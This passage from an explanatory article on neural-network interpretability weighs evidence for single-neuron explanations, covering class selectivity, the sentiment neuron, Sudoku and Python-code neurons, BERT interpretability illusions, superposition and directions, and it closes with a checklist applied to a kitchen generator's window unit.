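A negative α discourages selectivity in the network's units, and a positive α encourages it. When Leavitt and Morcos discouraged selectivity in ResNet18, the network's accuracy on new images rose by more than two points. In another network, ResNet20, they cut mean selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without losing any accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about two points. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

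Leavitt and Morcos tested whether training had merely moved selectivity from single units into combinations of units. They searched for the most selective combinations and concluded that training had reduced selectivity there too.

This is strong evidence that a classifier can work well with few class-selective units, but weaker evidence about a classifier that already has them, because it may rely on them and perform worse if they are removed.

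Selectivity for a class also differs from selectivity for a concept. Suppose a unit in a CIFAR-10 network responds to fur, so its activation is 1 on cats, dogs, deer and horses and 0 on the other six classes. Its mean activation is 1 on any one of those animals and 3/9 on the other nine classes, so its class selectivity is (1 − 1/3) / (1 + 1/3), or 0.5, even if it tracks fur perfectly. Morcos and colleagues said in 2018 that they had not measured selectivity for features like this, and VGG-16's snow unit may be such a case.

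### A neuron for favourable reviews

The best-known case for a single-neuron explanation is the sentiment neuron. Radford and colleagues trained a network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character). They then applied a threshold to one unit's value to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. This was right for 92.30% of the test reviews, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units.

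The network wrote mostly glowing reviews when the unit's value was fixed at +1 and complaints when it was fixed at −1, though some of the complaints also contained favourable sentences such as "Great little item."

This is much better evidence than there is for unit 314. Few units have all three kinds of evidence that this one has: the unit predicts well on test data, the reviews come from a different source than the training text, and changing the unit changes the network's behaviour.

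The comparison shows that the other 4,095 units add little once the sentiment unit is known. It doesn't show that nearly all the network's information about sentiment is in that unit, as Radford and colleagues infer, because the other units might carry much of the same information. Testing this would require training a classifier on those 4,095 units alone. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2019 study by Donnelly and Roegiest in which removing the sentiment neuron had mixed effects on performance, as one would expect if other units can partly replace it. The unit can therefore make a review more positive or more negative without being the only thing that normally sets its tone.

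### Neurons for single Sudoku cells

A network that solves Sudoku puzzles provides a more complete case. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on records of a program filling in Sudoku grids. The network writes one placement at a time, such as "row 3, column 5 is a 9", and solves 97.5% of new puzzles.

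Kniazev and Fijalkow looked for neurons in the last layer that are much more active when the rules leave only one possible digit for a particular cell. They found 91. Of the grid's 81 cells, 71 have one such neuron and the other 10 have two.

They then took 1,000 positions in which two cells each had only one possible digit. For the cell that the network was about to fill, they set the activation of the corresponding neuron or neurons to its average value. The probability of the correct placement in that cell fell by 0.59. Its score, which the network converts into a probability, fell by 11.4, making it about 90,000 times less likely relative to a placement whose score stays the same. The other cell's score rose by only 0.66, but its probability rose a good deal because probabilities must add up to 1 and its score was now the higher of the two.

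The second cell makes this a strong control because it is on the same grid, is just as ready to be filled, and has its own neuron. General damage to the network therefore can't explain why only one placement lost its score.

The evidence supports saying that each of these neurons makes the network fill a particular cell now, but not that it puts a specific digit, such as a 9, there. Each neuron raises the scores of all nine digits for its cell by nearly the same amount, so it can't determine which digit is drawn. Earlier parts of the network do that, and the correct digit already ranks first for its cell in 98.77% of cases before the last layer's neurons act.

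Sudoku is also unusually well suited to single-neuron explanations. It has 81 cells, the network's last layer has 3,456 neurons, and a program can check without error whether a cell has only one possible digit left. A generator of kitchen images has to draw far more kinds of thing with 512 units in layer 5, and no program can define "large window" as precisely.

### Removing 7,373 neurons

Language models that handle ordinary text or code have to represent far more than 81 cells. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) looked for neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B linked to elements of the Python programming language, such as the *for* loop, which repeats an instruction. The model has 147,456 neurons of the kind he studied.

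For each element, Wilam generated prompts that use it and others that contain the same word but don't use it as that element, for example in a comment. Subtracting a neuron's average activation on the second group from its average on the first removes any response to the word itself. He then divided the difference by how much the neuron's activation normally varies, and selected the 5% of neurons with the highest scores, or 7,373 per element.

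To test whether these neurons matter, Wilam set them to zero and measured how well the model predicted symbols that Python's grammar requires at that point. He compared the result with the average effect of zeroing 200 random sets of the same size. In the fully trained model, zeroing the chosen neurons hurt predictions more than zeroing the random sets for 14 of the 16 elements tested. The median extra loss was 0.40 nats, which lowers the probability of the correct symbol by about a third. For *try*, which marks code that might fail, the extra loss was 5.95 nats, which divides that probability by about 380.

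The random sets are an important control, because zeroing 7,373 neurons of any kind could harm a model. The experiment is good evidence that the chosen sets contain neurons the model uses, but it can't identify any single neuron as the cause. It also doesn't show that the model needs thousands of neurons for a *for* loop, because the 5% cut-off is a convention and a much smaller set might account for most of the damage.

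Wilam's other results make a one-neuron account less likely. With 169 elements and 5% of neurons chosen for each, the average neuron belongs to about eight sets, and the neurons chosen for *for* tend to belong to many. Python also uses *for* to build a list in one line, and the sets for the two uses share only about a quarter of their neurons. That is five times the overlap expected by chance, but far below the 87% overlap between two separate searches for the same element. Even the phrase "the *for* neurons" would therefore be ambiguous between the two uses.

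Wilam also trained simple classifiers to detect each element from one layer's activations. In the trained model, about nine in ten reached at least 99% accuracy. When prediction is that easy, high accuracy is weak evidence about which neurons the model relies on.

### A label that fits one collection of text

A neuron can also seem to stand for a concept only because of the examples someone chose. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in BERT, a language model from Google. For neuron 221 in layer 12, for example, they took 164,246 sentences from a collection of questions and looked at the ones that activated the neuron most strongly. When this kind of search makes a neuron seem to represent something simpler than it does, they call the result an interpretability illusion. They attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's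 activations and partly to the narrow range of possible English sentences that any common collection of text covers.

Suppose, for example, that a neuron responds to lists of names. In a collection of sports reports, the sentences that activate it most would be team line-ups, and a researcher might call it a football neuron. In a collection of film reviews, it would look like an actor neuron. Each label would predict the neuron's activity well in its own collection, so testing it on new sentences from that collection would not expose the mistake. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend testing on several collections.

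Unit 150, the airplane unit in VGG-16, has passed a test of this sort. Bau and colleagues named it using scene photographs and then tested it on ImageNet. A generator is harder to test this way. The kitchen generator draws only kitchens, so giving it more random numbers produces only more kitchens.

### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. Each of the three neurons that together pick out "social security" is an example. One explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

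Suppose a layer has four neurons but must represent six things. Four neurons form six different pairs, so each thing can have its own pair.

| Thing | Active neurons |
|---|---|
| Window | 1 and 2 |
| Lamp | 1 and 3 |
| Oven | 1 and 4 |
| Sink | 2 and 3 |
| Chair | 2 and 4 |
| Plant | 3 and 4 |

If exactly one of the six is present at a time, you can identify it without error by reading all four neurons. Neuron 1 alone is a mediocre window detector. It is active for every window, but also for lamps and ovens, two of the other five things, so its balanced accuracy is 80%. Removing it would damage all three.

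The scheme fails when certain things appear together. A window and a plant activate all four neurons, and so do a lamp and a chair, so the activations don't distinguish one pair from the other. Superposition therefore works best for features that seldom occur at the same time. A kitchen may contain all six things, but a convolutional layer has separate activations for each position in the image, and usually only one object is visible at each position. An image generator can therefore use superposition even if its pictures are crowded.

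Unit 314's balanced accuracy of 78.2% is close to the 80% in this example, but neuron 1's errors are all false alarms, while the errors reported for unit 314 are misses, in which windows appear while the unit is inactive. Nobody has reported how many false alarms unit 314 produces, so superposition remains possible, but it isn't the obvious explanation for the misses.

### From neurons to directions

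If a feature is spread over several neurons, a researcher can read it as a weighted sum,

feature = d₁a₁ + d₂a₂ + … + dₙaₙ,

where a₁ to aₙ are the activations and the weights d₁ to dₙ define what researchers call a direction. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other. When n is large, however, it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles, and these interfere with each other only slightly.

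In the Sudoku network, Kniazev and Fijalkow found 243 directions, one for each digit in each row, column and 3×3 box, that show whether the digit is already there. Classifiers reading these directions in the middle layers made no errors. When the researchers changed three directions to indicate that a digit was already in a cell's row, column and box, the network's first choice changed in 99% of cases. Even in this network, which is favourable to single-neuron explanations, a single last-layer neuron can explain the final decision to fill a cell, but explaining which digit goes there requires directions.

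Much current work therefore explains networks through directions or learned features instead of single neurons. Some of these features come from sparse autoencoders, which researchers have also applied to image generators. Wilam gives three reasons for the shift: single neurons can mix several meanings, lists of important neurons often have no clear threshold, and results did not carry over from one study to the next. He also notes that learned features come from a second model, which may have its own errors, whereas a neuron is part of the original network, so researchers can remove it or follow it through training.

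Directions also need careful testing. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that experiments which alter a few directions at once can create interpretability illusions too. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this definition of an illusion would also reject sensible explanations. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method. The dispute is about what an intervention proves, a question that applies equally to single neurons.

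### A checklist

Oikarinen and colleagues count a neuron, a direction or a learned feature as a unit if it gives one number for each input. The tests below apply to all three.

How many tests a unit must pass depends on what someone wants to do with it. Someone who only wants to predict early on that a kitchen will have a window needs a unit that predicts well, whether or not it causes anything. Someone who wants to edit pictures needs a unit with a causal effect, and can tolerate misses. The claim "The generator drew this window because of unit 314" requires more, because the unit must cause the window and be enough to explain it on its own.

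Fresh data means different examples from the ones used to choose the unit, its label and its threshold. Oikarinen and colleagues also require fresh data for testing any explanation, because a label can fit chance features of the examples that suggested it. Testing on a different kind of data is a separate check, as the hypothetical football neuron shows. For the kitchen generator, this could mean searching for input numbers that make it reproduce unusual real kitchens, and having people or a second segmentation network check the windows.

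A causal test should also report what value replaces the unit's activation. In CIFAR-10 networks, Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average did more damage than fixing them at zero. Those networks turn every negative activation into zero, so zero is an ordinary value for their units. The kitchen generator only shrinks negative activations, so the result may not apply to it. Trying both zero and the average would be safest.

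| Test | Convincing evidence | Unit 314 as an explanation of large windows |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts on fresh data | High balanced accuracy on pictures that played no part in choosing the unit or threshold | Partly passes: 78.2%, but Bau and colleagues do not say whether they chose the threshold on separate pictures |
| Few misses | The unit is above its threshold in nearly all pictures with large windows | Fails: large windows often appear without it, though the exact rate is unknown |
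| Few false alarms | Nearly all pictures above the threshold have large windows, in an ordinary sample | Unknown: no separate rate reported |
| Causes | Windows disappear or appear when the unit changes, and change much less when an equally active unit does | Unknown: the published generator experiments change groups of units for other concepts |
| Alone | The unit's state settles whether there is a window, whatever the other units are doing | Probably fails, because something else seems to draw the windows it misses |
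| Holds on other data | The label still fits unusual kitchens and a different way of marking windows | Unknown: the reported test uses ordinary generated kitchens and one segmentation network |
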